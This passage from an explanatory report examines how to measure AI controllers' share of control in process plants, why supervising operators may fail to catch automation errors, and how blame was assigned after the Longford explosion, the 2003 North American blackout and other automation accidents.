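where d is the distance to the goal, Δ is the difference between the two commands, and d₀ and Δ₀ are the largest values the design allows. If both are at half their maximum, the human's weight is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, which leaves 0.625 for the machine. When the disagreement reaches Δ₀, the human's weight falls to zero. This may suit a robot with a poor radio link. In a plant, it would take away the operator's influence just when the operator disagreed most strongly with the AI, perhaps because of something that the sensors had missed.

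The weight also measures influence over a command, not a share of the result. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) notes that a blended action can be worse than either original, and *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) notes that two safe inputs can combine into an unsafe path. A plant could have the same problem with a large fan that shakes dangerously at about half speed. If the operator asks for 40 percent, the AI asks for 60 percent and the weight a is 0.5, the fan runs at 50 percent. Neither chose the dangerous speed, and it would make little sense to call each half responsible for it.

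An investigator who knows both commands and the result can work backwards to the weight:

a = (u − u_human) / (u_AI − u_human)

For the valve, this gives (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75. The calculation needs two different commands for the same valve at the same moment. If the operator and the AI ask for the same opening, the formula divides zero by zero, and any weight is consistent with the record. If they take turns, a is undefined because there is only one command at a time. While the AI controller runs the valve, for example, there is no u_human. The formula also fails when the operator adjusts the feed while the AI adjusts the cooling, because their commands go to different equipment.

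*Natural Gradient Shared Control* treats switching and blending as separate. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) instead treats switching as a special case of blending in which one side has all the weight, so the AI's weight, a, is 1 during its turn and 0 during the operator's. This is consistent, but a then records only whose turn it was, and its average over a shift is the share of time the AI was on. The same paper also notes that some commands, such as "up" from the human and "right" from the software, can't be blended into one definite command. A plant would have the same problem if the operator wanted a pump on and the AI wanted it off.

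### Counting what happened in operation

The share of time that a controller is switched on is easy to calculate from a plant's records, and it can differ greatly from what the designers intended. The International Society of Automation cites an engineer named Ender, who found that plants were running 30 percent of their control loops in manual. At that rate, a plant designed with 100 automatic loops might run only about 70 of them automatically. A British energy-efficiency programme reported in 2001 that loops in manual were a major source of operating losses. Desborough and Miller, in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, drew on Honeywell's experience and found that installed controllers "in many cases operate very poorly". These findings are more than twenty years old and concern conventional controllers, so they can't show how often operators switch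 off learned ones today.

A low share of time in automatic control is often a sign of a bad controller. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) advises engineers to look for faulty loops first among those that operators always keep in manual, because operators quickly lose patience with controllers that work badly. A high share is harder to interpret. The operators may trust the controller, may have stopped checking it, or may be unsure whether they are allowed to turn it off, as some were at Yokkaichi.

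"On" can also mean several things. Control Station's *Why Are Control Loops Operated in Manual Mode?* describes staff who lose confidence in a model predictive controller because its models are out of date. They may "step it down", which leaves the loops below it in automatic but stops it from choosing their setpoints. A record that distinguishes only between automatic and manual would not show this change.

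Another measure is the share of actuators that the AI moves. Reporting this share would have corrected the impression that an AI ran the whole plant at Yokkaichi. But the measure counts all valves equally, and the two valves the AI moved there largely determined how well the column ran. Owners also have to decide what counts as moving a valve, because an AI controller may change a setpoint and leave an ordinary control loop to move the valve, or affect the valve by replacing a sensor reading, as Honeywell's software can.

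Counting the operator's actions can also overstate how much control the operator has lost. Isaksson and Gamer report that an automated start-up for a Norwegian gas field saved about 5,000 operator clicks. This saved a lot of work, but the operator may not have lost much control, since most of the clicks may have followed a set procedure. The automation came from what the supplier and the customer had learned over years of running such platforms.

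One measure of AI control is the size of the operating envelope, the limits within which the AI may act. For a single valve, this is the range the AI may use divided by the valve's full range, so an AI controller that may keep a valve between 45 and 55 percent open has 10 percent of the full range. Envelopes can also limit how fast a value changes or which equipment the AI may use. In *OperAItor* (2026), which tests AI agents on a simulated chemical plant, an agent can request changes to permitted setpoints, production rates and standby equipment, but can't set a valve to an arbitrary value. The simulator records each command at four stages: the control system's original request, the value after any supervisory change, the value after the protective layer has applied its limits, and what the equipment actually delivers. Comparing the four shows whether the AI's choice reached the process.

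The width of the envelope doesn't measure how much harm is possible inside it. Moving a valve near a critical point by 2 percent can cause trouble, while another valve could go from closed to fully open with little effect. A limit on each move may also fail to limit the combined effect of several moves. In Alhazmi's simulation, five approved changes drained a vessel.

The last measure is who may veto the AI's actions, and how long they have to do it. That time starts when the operator can first see what the AI is doing or about to do, and ends when it is too late to prevent the harm. If a change appears on the screen at 3:00 and the damage becomes unavoidable at 3:04, the operator has four minutes to notice the change, understand it and act. An operator who needs six minutes is allowed to veto the action but can't do so in time.

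### One night shift, measured in every way

A hypothetical distillation unit has 40 control valves and a night shift from 7 pm to 7 am. An AI controller sets two of the valves, one that lets in steam to heat the column and one that drains liquid from the bottom. Ordinary control loops run another 34 at setpoints the operator chooses, and the operator works the remaining four by hand. The owner lets the AI set each of its two valves between 45 and 55 percent open. The AI makes a move every minute without asking, the screen shows every move, and the operator can switch the AI off at any time. Because the column responds slowly, the operator has about ten minutes to reverse a bad move before it does harm.

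At 2 am an analyser fails, and the AI controller hands control of its two valves to the operator. An hour later the analyser is working again, and the operator switches the AI back on.

The AI was on for 11 of the shift's 12 hours (92 percent) and moved 2 of the 40 valves (5 percent). Multiplying valves by hours combines these measures and gives the AI 22 of 480 valve-hours, a little under 5 percent. The operator directly controlled 50 valve-hours, about 10 percent, and ordinary control loops handled the other 408, or 85 percent, so a small share for the AI doesn't mean that a person controlled the rest.

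| Measure | Result for the shift | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Ten levels | Level 7 for 11 hours, level 1 for one hour | Describing what the operator must approve and will hear about |
| Four stages | High at every stage for the AI's two valves while it is on | Deciding which tasks to automate and what to train operators for |
| Plant autonomy levels | 3 on Yokogawa's scale; 2 or 3 on ABB's | Rough comparison of plants on the same scale |
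| Blending weight a | Undefined, or an average of 0.92 by the switching convention | Systems that really mix two commands for the same equipment |
| Time switched on | 92 percent | Finding out whether operators use the controller |
| Share of valves | 5 percent | Showing how far the AI has spread through a plant |
| Operating envelope | 10 percent of each valve's range | Limiting what the AI can do, and checking the limits before start-up |
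| Veto | The operator, with about ten minutes | Judging whether the operator could have prevented harm |

This arrangement fits two levels of ABB's scale. The operator switches the AI on and sets its targets, as at level 2, but also takes over when it can't continue, as at level 3. A law that covers infrastructure controlled by AI "in whole or in part" could apply without a choice between 5 and 92 percent, because both figures mean partial control.

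Suppose a pump below the column runs dry at 5 am because the AI has kept the drain valve too far open. The AI's 5 percent share of the valves is no reason to think its part was small, because that share included the drain valve. If the pump instead runs dry at 2:30 am, while the operator is working the valve, the AI's 92 percent share of the shift doesn't show that it caused the damage. The investigators would still have to check whether the AI had left the liquid dangerously low when it handed over at 2 am.

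For an inquiry, a minute-by-minute record of who or what was setting the relevant valve, and within what limits, is much more useful than averages over a shift. Investigators also need to know how long the operator had to step in. From this they could tell who or what controlled the valve, but not how much of the outcome was due to the operator. Douer and Meyer estimate that separately, using a calculation based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

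## Can operators who supervise an AI controller still control the process?

An operator who has ten minutes to reverse an AI controller's bad move may still fail. The operator has to notice the move, see that it is bad, know what to do instead and be able to do it. People who hold a supervising operator responsible usually assume that all of this was possible. Laboratory experiments suggest that operators are less likely to be able to do all of this as the machine takes over more of the work. Researchers disagree about whether the same is true of experienced crews in real control rooms.

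### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic reasons to doubt that operators supervising an automated controller can still control the process. The paper covers plants run by conventional computers, but most of its argument applies to any machine that does the routine work while a person watches.

In Bainbridge's account, a designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much of the job as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, knowledge of the process and an up-to-date picture of its state. She argued that automation weakens all three.

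Manual skill fades without practice. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the process settles quickly. Inexperienced operators make it swing above and below the target. After a long period of only watching, a formerly experienced operator may perform like a beginner, and may not be able to tell whether a fault or their own corrections are causing the swings. But when an operator has to take over, the process is probably already behaving abnormally, so controlling it takes more skill than usual.

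Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

Operators need time to understand what a process is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't get that time. In the hypothetical distillation unit described earlier, a bad move does harm after about ten minutes, so an operator who needed 15 minutes to catch up would be too late.

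Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring operators to keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose the cooling pipes of a reactor slowly clog. The controller holds the temperature at 120 °C by opening the cooling valve from 40 percent to 60, then 80, then 100. The displayed temperature stays normal until the valve is fully open, then starts to climb. An operator who takes over at that point has no spare cooling left. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual changes, such as the valve's steady opening, and to make their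 own failures obvious.

Finally, the owner installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better and faster than a person, so operators cannot check those decisions as they happen. They can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If operators must check the details, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even when this is less efficient. A learned controller may work in ways they cannot follow, and some of the steam savings at Yokkaichi may have come from the moves that surprised the operators.

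Bainbridge supported this reasoning with scattered studies, not with a test of the whole argument. Later researchers tested parts of it.

### Losing track and trusting too much

Psychologists use the term situation awareness for knowing what is happening in a process, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Operators lose this awareness when the machine does the work and their attention goes elsewhere. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, or to act on a wrong warning or recommendation. In the earlier example of the false overflow alarm, an operator who opened the drain without looking at a working gauge beside it would have made the second mistake.

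Relying too much on the AI and losing track of the plant's state can occur separately. An operator may know exactly what the plant is doing and still defer to the AI, while one who distrusts the AI may have little idea of the plant's state.

To rely on a machine appropriately, people need to know how often it is right, and they learn this slowly. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalysed three experiments in which 260 students identified ships using an automated aid. After each ship, the students found out whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. In some conditions, its accuracy switched between 95 and 55 percent after every 40 ships, without warning. The students' estimates moved towards the true figure but lagged behind it, and the aid's most recent answer strongly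 affected these estimates.

Operators may well learn more slowly than these students did. Nobody tells them after each valve movement whether the AI chose well, and a column may take a long time to show the result. If the owner retrains the controller or changes the feedstock, the operators' trust may still reflect how the controller performed before the change.

People can also trust a machine too little. In the earlier ship-steering experiment that Pharmer and colleagues built on, students followed the aid 71 percent of the time overall, less often than the aid was right. Ships passed more than twice as far apart when students followed the aid as when they did not. Overriding an AI controller therefore doesn't necessarily make a plant safer, and an inquiry can't treat every failure to override as a mistake.

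### Does more automation make failures worse?

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise and defend their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which rises as a machine does more of the work or takes over later stages of it. The lumberjack effect, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder, is that more automation improves performance while the machine works but worsens it when the machine fails.

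The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and correlated this order with performance. A correlation of +1 would mean that performance always rose with automation, and −1 that it always fell. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine work, across 16 experiments. It was −0.34 in the nine experiments that tested how well people did the task by hand after the automation broke down. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased, but less consistently. Of the 11 experiments that measured it, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain.

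The pattern was stronger in six experiments comparing machines that only analysed the situation with machines that also helped choose the action. The correlations in those experiments were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown, though the second figure apparently comes from only two of the six. One explanation is that choosing actions keeps people engaged with the process. If so, AI controllers pose the greater risk, because they always choose the action.

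These correlations show the direction and consistency of an effect, but not its size. An owner can't use them to estimate how many more minutes an operator would need, for instance. Also, most participants were students doing simplified tasks.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same predictions on licensed crews who carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. They found no effect on workload or on how well crews performed when something failed. They advised caution in applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

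Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested the effect. The automation was a computerised system that helped crews test the plant's pressure relief equipment. In the failure condition a valve did not close, but the system kept working. The experimenters measured situation awareness by asking crews how important certain readings were, and a person can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance. The crews also reported more trouble with being "out of the loop" as automation increased.

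The objection about the valve is only partly convincing. Equipment failures are realistic emergencies, and an owner would want to know that crews can handle them while using more automation. But after an accident involving an AI controller, investigators often have to ask whether the operator could have caught the AI's own mistake. The nuclear experiment didn't test that, and with so few crews it could easily have missed a real effect.

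In a response to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that simple and complex technological systems differ in kind, so researchers cannot reliably use experimental data to predict how people will perform in a complex plant. If they are right, their own result is also hard to extend to a refinery with a learned controller.

### AI advice in a simulated chemical plant

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, tested AI advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. Most of the 48 volunteers were students, many of them taking master's degrees in chemical engineering. One group used on-screen procedures, and the other also had an AI that diagnosed faults and recommended actions.

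The AI had two parts. A probability model of the plant identified the likely fault and recommended a range for the new setting, and a program trained by reinforcement learning then proposed an exact value. When the automatic nitrogen supply to a tank failed, for example, the model recommended a flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour and the program proposed 5.6, but the operator still had to make the change. The software would have ignored a proposal outside the recommended range.

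Participants with the AI reacted faster and performed better overall than those without it in two scenarios involving the tank. The two groups did not differ significantly in the third scenario, where the reactor was at risk of overheating.

The researchers also interrupted participants to ask about the current state of the plant and what would happen next. The group with the AI scored significantly lower. But when participants rated their own situation awareness after each scenario, the groups did not differ significantly. People may therefore not notice when they have lost track of the plant's state, so an operator's own account may be a weak guide to what they understood at the time.

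Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the AI reduced workload, but their results only partly support this. Participants with the AI felt less frustrated, but their overall workload scores did not differ significantly. Their heart rates were somewhat lower, but the difference was borderline on one statistical test and not significant on another. The experiment does show that the AI's users knew less about the process. It did not test whether they would miss a mistake by the AI, because all three faults were in the plant.

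Simpler changes can also help operators. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of support among 92 participants in the same simulated plant. One group had an alarm system that filtered out less important alarms. In the overheating scenario, which set off a flood of alarms, this group let the reactor reach a dangerous temperature significantly less often than a group without the filter. The filter made no significant difference to errors in the two easier scenarios. The overheating result is tentative because it was one of 31 comparisons between the two groups, but it suggests that an operator's ability to step in depends partly on equipment unrelated to AI.

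### Do explanations help operators catch errors?

One proposed remedy is transparency, which here means showing operators what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments. Transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding to workload, both when people responded to a machine's proposals and when they supervised it. But results varied between tasks and displays. About half the experiments concerned military work, one concerned nuclear power and none concerned chemical plants.

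Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, were less encouraged by the evidence for the field's leading framework. The framework came out of US military research and divides information into levels, such as the machine's current state, reasoning and predicted outcomes. Adding levels only sometimes improved performance and had little or no effect on situation awareness. Designers had also put different information under the same level, so the experiments didn't all test the same thing.

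The kind of explanation seems to matter. Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students that their ship-steering aid considered safety, efficiency and the navigation rules. The students followed its advice more often than those in the earlier experiment, and steered more safely. But the researchers had also changed the aid to take account of the navigation rules, so the explanation may not have caused all of the improvement. In a second experiment, showing half the students how confident the aid was in each recommendation brought no benefit.

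Students also followed the aid less on harder problems, where the researchers had expected them to rely on it more. The aid made more mistakes on those problems, and the students appear to have lost trust in it as a result.

The aid in the first experiment was wrong in only 4 of the 32 cases that required a turn, so a student could have improved by obeying it more often, without getting better at catching its mistakes. To find out whether an explanation helps operators supervise an AI controller, researchers would need to count separately how often people accept the controller's mistakes and how often they reject its good decisions. A persuasive explanation could lead people to reject fewer good decisions but accept more mistakes.

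### When either side can take control

Supervision becomes more complicated when either the machine or the operator can start a handover. Bainbridge describes an early experiment by Chu and Rouse in which the computer took over some decisions when the operator became too busy. The computer did this when one other task was waiting if the operator was controlling by hand, or when three were waiting if an autopilot was on.

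A rule like this can relieve an overloaded operator, but control can then move without the operator asking. Bainbridge points out that operators need to know which tasks the computer is handling and how. Otherwise they face the same confusion as a human team that hasn't clearly divided its work. Bainbridge also cites research showing that people need time to switch from watching to controlling, even when the switch is their own decision.

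Suppose an AI controller hands control of a column to the operator because an analyser has failed. The operator sees that the liquid level is high and opens the drain valve to 60 percent. When the analyser recovers, the AI controller automatically takes back control and returns the valve to 50 percent. The operator, who missed the message about the change, sees the level rising again and suspects that the valve is stuck. The AI was formally in charge from the moment it took over, but an operator who believed they still had control would be looking for a fault in the valve when the controller had moved it.

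People do not always hand over work when a designer would expect them to. Bainbridge quotes Sinaiko's observation that people were willing to let a computer do most of the work when there was little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy. A handover rule based only on workload could therefore give the machine control just when the operator wants it back. In another study Bainbridge cites, a computer aid worsened performance because the operator made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer.

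In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed experienced British railway signallers at work in four control centres for 90 minutes each. An automatic system chooses routes for trains using the timetable while the signaller watches. The system doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict this from experience. To intervene, they can switch the system off completely, block it from one section of track, or set a route before it does.

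Signallers rarely switch the whole system off except during extreme disruption, but they often make small interventions. This gives them more choice than an operator who can only stop the AI and take over everything. To intervene this way, signallers need to be able to predict what the machine will do. Laboratory studies have usually found that trust depends most on how reliable and competent a machine is, but in this study, understanding the machine was the strongest aspect of trust. All the signallers used a mature and highly reliable system, which may explain part of the difference.

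### What real control requires

An operator has real control over what an AI controller does only if they have enough information, time, skill and authority, and a workable alternative action. Philosophers and lawyers debate similar conditions under the name "meaningful human control". If each of these five conditions held in 90 percent of emergencies, independently of the others, all five would hold together in only about 59 percent (0.9^5). They are probably not independent, since a severe emergency can remove several at once.

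Operators need to know the state of the plant, what the AI is doing and who is in charge. Some of this information should reach them without passing through the AI, because a wrong reading supplied by software can mislead both the AI and the operators. Bainbridge favoured wiring the main displays directly to the process, so that operators would still have them when the computer failed.

In an emergency, the operator needs enough time to do everything required. A better alarm can provide more time, and so can a well-rehearsed first response that slows the problem down, but the operator can't improve the alarm or rehearse the response once the emergency has begun.

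Operators need regular practice to keep their skills. Bainbridge suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that is unrealistic, giving them time on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training also has to teach general ways of solving problems. Operators of the most reliable automation may need the most training, because they get the least practice from real faults. An owner who cuts training because the AI hardly ever fails therefore makes operators less able to supervise it, and may later blame them for supervising it badly.

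Operators need the authority to override the controller in practice as well as in the rules. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. The operators were technically able to override the automation, but the managers' presence discouraged them from doing so. The phone calls at Yokkaichi suggest that a clear written rule would also save time.

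Even an operator with all of this needs a better option than letting the AI continue. At Yokkaichi, the only alternative was to work both valves by hand. In the overheating scenario at the simulated formaldehyde plant, the operator could not repair the fault from the control room and could only keep the reactor's temperature down while a colleague fixed the cooling system on site. It would be unfair to blame that operator for not repairing the fault, but they could still be held responsible for how they managed the temperature.

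Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Some processes have to keep running, and some failures develop within seconds, too fast for any person to respond. For those failures, Bainbridge called for a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, the owner should not build the process.

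## Who was held responsible when automated plants and grids failed?

When an automated plant or grid fails, the first explanation is often that an operator made a mistake. After months of studying the evidence, investigators may instead find that the operator lacked something needed for real control, such as information or training, that someone else was responsible for providing. This happened after the 1998 explosion at the Longford gas plant in Australia. After the North American blackout of 2003 and the Iberian blackout of 2025, official investigators looked mainly at companies and grid organisations.

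All three systems used conventional automation rather than machine-learned controllers, so investigators could trace most of the automatic actions to settings that engineers had chosen. This would be harder with a learned controller.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blame for an accident in an automated system can fall on the nearest human operator, even when that person had little control over what the system did. The paper's title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, and people continue to think of the technology as sound. This can happen without anyone intending it, as a result of how engineers design a system, how regulators certify it and how journalists report on it.

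One of her two main examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline. The plant's managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters, one of which set off the accident.

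A presidential commission found deeper problems at the plant, but it also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. An official inquiry can therefore reinforce the first explanation of an accident as well as correct it.

Her other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one pilot raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. At the steepest angles, the computer rejected its readings and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. French investigators listed several causes, including training and the feedback the aircraft gave its crew, but American news outlets focused on the pilots.

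Elish adds that regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When an accident follows a handover that meets this standard, only the pilot, of everything in the system, can officially have failed. An owner could create the same problem by judging an AI controller only on whether it hands over in time.

Elish doesn't claim that operators always get the blame. In the mid-1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led technicians to give patients massive overdoses. The screen showed that the machine had not delivered the dose, so they gave it again. The *New York Times* blamed the computer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians had no way of knowing about the fault except from patients who felt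 pain.

Elish concludes that operators are most likely to be blamed immediately after a highly publicised accident. The comparison also suggests that they are more likely to be blamed if they could see that something was wrong. She studied a few famous cases and their news coverage, so her evidence doesn't establish how common the pattern is.

### Longford, 1998

Esso opened Gas Plant 1 at Longford, in the state of Victoria, in 1969. The plant washed cold natural gas with a light oil, which absorbed the heavier hydrocarbons. It then heated the oil to recover these hydrocarbons and pumped the oil round again. On the way back, the hot oil passed through heat exchangers, steel vessels in which it warmed the cold oil coming the other way. One of these vessels, GP905, normally ran at about 100 °C.

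According to the coroner in *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*, about 30 percent of the plant's instruments were on a computer system, and most of the others were air-driven originals from 1969. Bob Weiss, an engineer who helped the official inquiry reconstruct the accident, gave an almost minute-by-minute account of it in the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018).

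The night before the accident, unusually large amounts of liquid condensed out of the gas and collected at the bottom of a tower. A temperature valve there had been faulty for more than a week. When the liquid became too cold, an automatic control restricted its outflow, so the level rose, and shortly before 6 am it passed the top of the gauge. Jim Ward took over the control panel at 7 am, and nobody told him about the level.

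At 8:19 am, an automatic trip stopped one set of oil pumps because too little oil was flowing through them. A second set stopped at 8:30. The trips protected the pumps from damage, as designed, but also cut off the hot oil. Cold liquid kept flowing through GP905, which cooled to about −48 °C within roughly an hour, making its steel brittle.

The operators could see ice on the pipes and a leak from a neighbouring heat exchanger. They tried several times to restart the pumps, possibly without knowing that they had to hold the start button down until the oil was flowing. They thought of the lost oil as a production problem. At about 10:40 the acting supervisor decided to shut the plant down. By 11:14 gas had stopped coming in, but the vessels were still under pressure.

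Around noon a group of supervisors decided to warm the leaking exchanger by restarting the flow of oil. Some hot oil reached GP905, and at 12:25 the vessel cracked open. The escaping vapour drifted to gas-fired heaters about 170 metres away and caught fire. The accident killed Wilson and Lowery, injured eight other employees and cut off natural gas to homes and businesses in Victoria for about two weeks.

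#### Too many alarms

The operators had no system for ranking their many alarms. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes the sociologist Andrew Hopkins as saying that they had to deal with at least three or four hundred alarms a day. Esso's investigators counted 8,500 in one 12-hour shift during an earlier incident, or about 12 a minute. An industry guide now recommends an average of no more than one every ten minutes in steady operation, or 72 in a 12-hour shift.

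The tower's high-level alarm went off so often that operators regarded it as a nuisance. One operator, who had run the plant this way the night before the accident, said he saw no danger in it. The Royal Commission thought the lack of priorities among the alarms might explain why Ward failed to respond properly to the most important alarm of the morning, the one for the first set of pumps.

But Ward faced far fewer than 8,500 alarms that day. Weiss found that the old control panel produced relatively few. The main distraction was a modern computer system in a neighbouring unit, which raised an alarm every few minutes after that unit shut down. The unit served only to improve efficiency, and with hindsight the operators should have ignored it. Instead, they spent an hour and a half trying to restart it while GP905 was dangerously cold.

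#### From the operator to the owner

Esso blamed its staff, singling out Ward in its final submission to the Royal Commission, and control operators at the plant responded with a sit-in, the World Socialist Web Site reported in *Sit-in at Esso gas plant after worker blamed for explosion* (1999). Hopkins, who gave expert evidence to the Commission, argued that companies often blame staff after major accidents, according to Understanding Society's *Safety and accident analysis* (2019).

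In June 1999, the Commission instead found that neither the operators nor their supervisors knew how dangerous it was to lose the hot oil, because Esso had trained them inadequately. They also had no current procedure for the situation. Earlier instructions had told operators to shut off the flow from the towers, which would have prevented the accident, but hadn't explained why. Esso dropped that instruction when it standardised its procedures.

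Esso had other chances to discover the danger. It budgeted for a systematic hazard study of the plant every year from 1995 to 1998 but never carried one out. It moved the plant's engineers to Melbourne, about two hours away, without assessing the risk. On 28 August 1998, four weeks before the explosion, the plant lost its hot oil in a similar way but shut down safely. Nobody filed an incident report, because staff rarely reported upsets that caused no injury or damage.

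The people on site had more than 200 years of combined experience at the plant, so inexperience doesn't explain what they missed. The judge who later sentenced Esso said that only one man had recognised the danger, a fitter who had learned about such hazards in the navy and who left the area just before the explosion. The judge may have slightly overstated this, because the production coordinator told investigators he had known that an impact could break very cold steel. He was standing near GP905, trying to redirect the oil, just before the vessel failed.

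The Commission, in Weiss's words, "exonerated" the operators and supervisors, although it criticised the poor handover between shifts, the thin logbook entries and the habit of running the plant with alarms active. These lapses may have contributed to the accident, but the Commission thought that Esso's managers should have supervised working practices and corrected them.

Esso pleaded not guilty to 11 charges under workplace safety law, and a jury convicted it on every one, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Australian court convicts Esso for Longford gas plant explosion* (2001). The judge fined the company A$2 million and called the explosion "the responsibility of Esso; no one else".

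The coroner also named only Esso as having contributed to the deaths, and treated individuals' actions as background. One reason was that the experts never identified the cause of the first upset that morning, and found equipment faults the operators could not see, such as a valve stuck partly open. It would be hard to blame Ward for failing to explain the upset during his shift when investigators couldn't explain it with simulations and months of work.

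Longford fits Elish's account at first, because Esso blamed an operator who didn't understand the danger. The Commission then cleared him. It could compel witnesses and documents, and lawyers for 13 parties tested the evidence in open hearings. But Weiss thinks the state government called the inquiry because of public anger about cold showers, not because two men had died. If the accident had killed two men without cutting off the city's gas, Esso's version might have gone unchallenged.

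Esso was also defending itself more than its automation. Companies can blame workers this way at a plant with no automation, so the case only partly supports Elish's claim that people blame operators to protect a technology.

### The North American blackout, 2003

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio spread across parts of eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, set up by the two governments, traced the start of the blackout to the Ohio utility FirstEnergy. The table follows the task force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). MISO was the regional body responsible for monitoring the reliability of FirstEnergy's grid, and AEP was a neighbouring utility.

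| Time | Event | What FirstEnergy's operators knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls | They receive no warning that it has failed |
| 14:27 | A high-voltage line touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects | No alarm; AEP calls at 14:32, but an operator dismisses the information |
| 14:41 to 14:54 | The main server fails, then its backup | The computers page the IT staff, who don't tell the operators |
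| 15:05 | Another line touches a tree and shuts down at 44 percent of its rated load | No alarm |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server and believe they have fixed it | The alarms are still frozen |
| 15:32 | A third line touches a tree and shuts down at 88 percent of its rated load | No alarm; MISO calls about an overload at 15:36 |
| 15:41 | The line from 14:27 shuts down for good | An operator tells the IT staff about the alarms at 15:42 |
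| 16:05 | The loss of another major line sets off the wider collapse | |

The alarm program had stalled while processing a single alarm, and new data piled up behind it. When the main server failed, the system automatically moved its programs, including the still-stalled alarm program, to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, screens that normally updated every 1 to 3 seconds could take up to 59 seconds.

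Most of the control system was still collecting correct data. If the operators had known the alarms had failed, they could have searched the displays by hand, although this would have been slow. Instead, they took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. When people telephoned to report trouble, the operators dismissed the reports based on their out-of-date picture of the grid.

FirstEnergy's operators did have clues. Besides AEP and MISO, staff at a nuclear plant and at FirstEnergy's own eastern control centre called about possible line failures. Pens on the control room's chart recorders were drawing flat lines, but there is no sign that anyone noticed. The operators were therefore in a better position than the Therac-25 technicians to suspect a fault. But each caller knew only part of what was happening, and the operators had no working alarm or map of the whole grid to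 help them connect the reports.

After an operator reported the problem at 15:42, the IT staff and operators discussed a complete restart of the control system. They decided against it because the grid was already precarious and the operators would have had even less information during the restart. FirstEnergy learned only later that day that a complete restart was the only way to fix the fault.

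#### Software, operators, company and oversight

The task force put the main responsibility on the company from its first report, in November 2003. A trade journalist summed up that report in a headline, Shepard's *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* (2003). In the final version the following April, the task force added a further group of causes, making four:

- FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council had not understood how vulnerable the Cleveland and Akron area was to unstable voltage.
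- FirstEnergy did not recognise that its grid was deteriorating.
- FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its lines.
- The organisations overseeing the wider grid, including MISO, had not given effective support as events unfolded.

The task force did not give the alarm software its own group of causes. It treated the software's failure as a set of failures by FirstEnergy, which had no procedure for keeping operators informed about the state of their tools, no effective communication between IT staff and operators, no proper tests after repairs and no backup display. NERC, the industry's reliability body, took the same approach in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), insisting that the causes were decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, not "inanimate events" such as a failed alarm processor or a tree touching a line.

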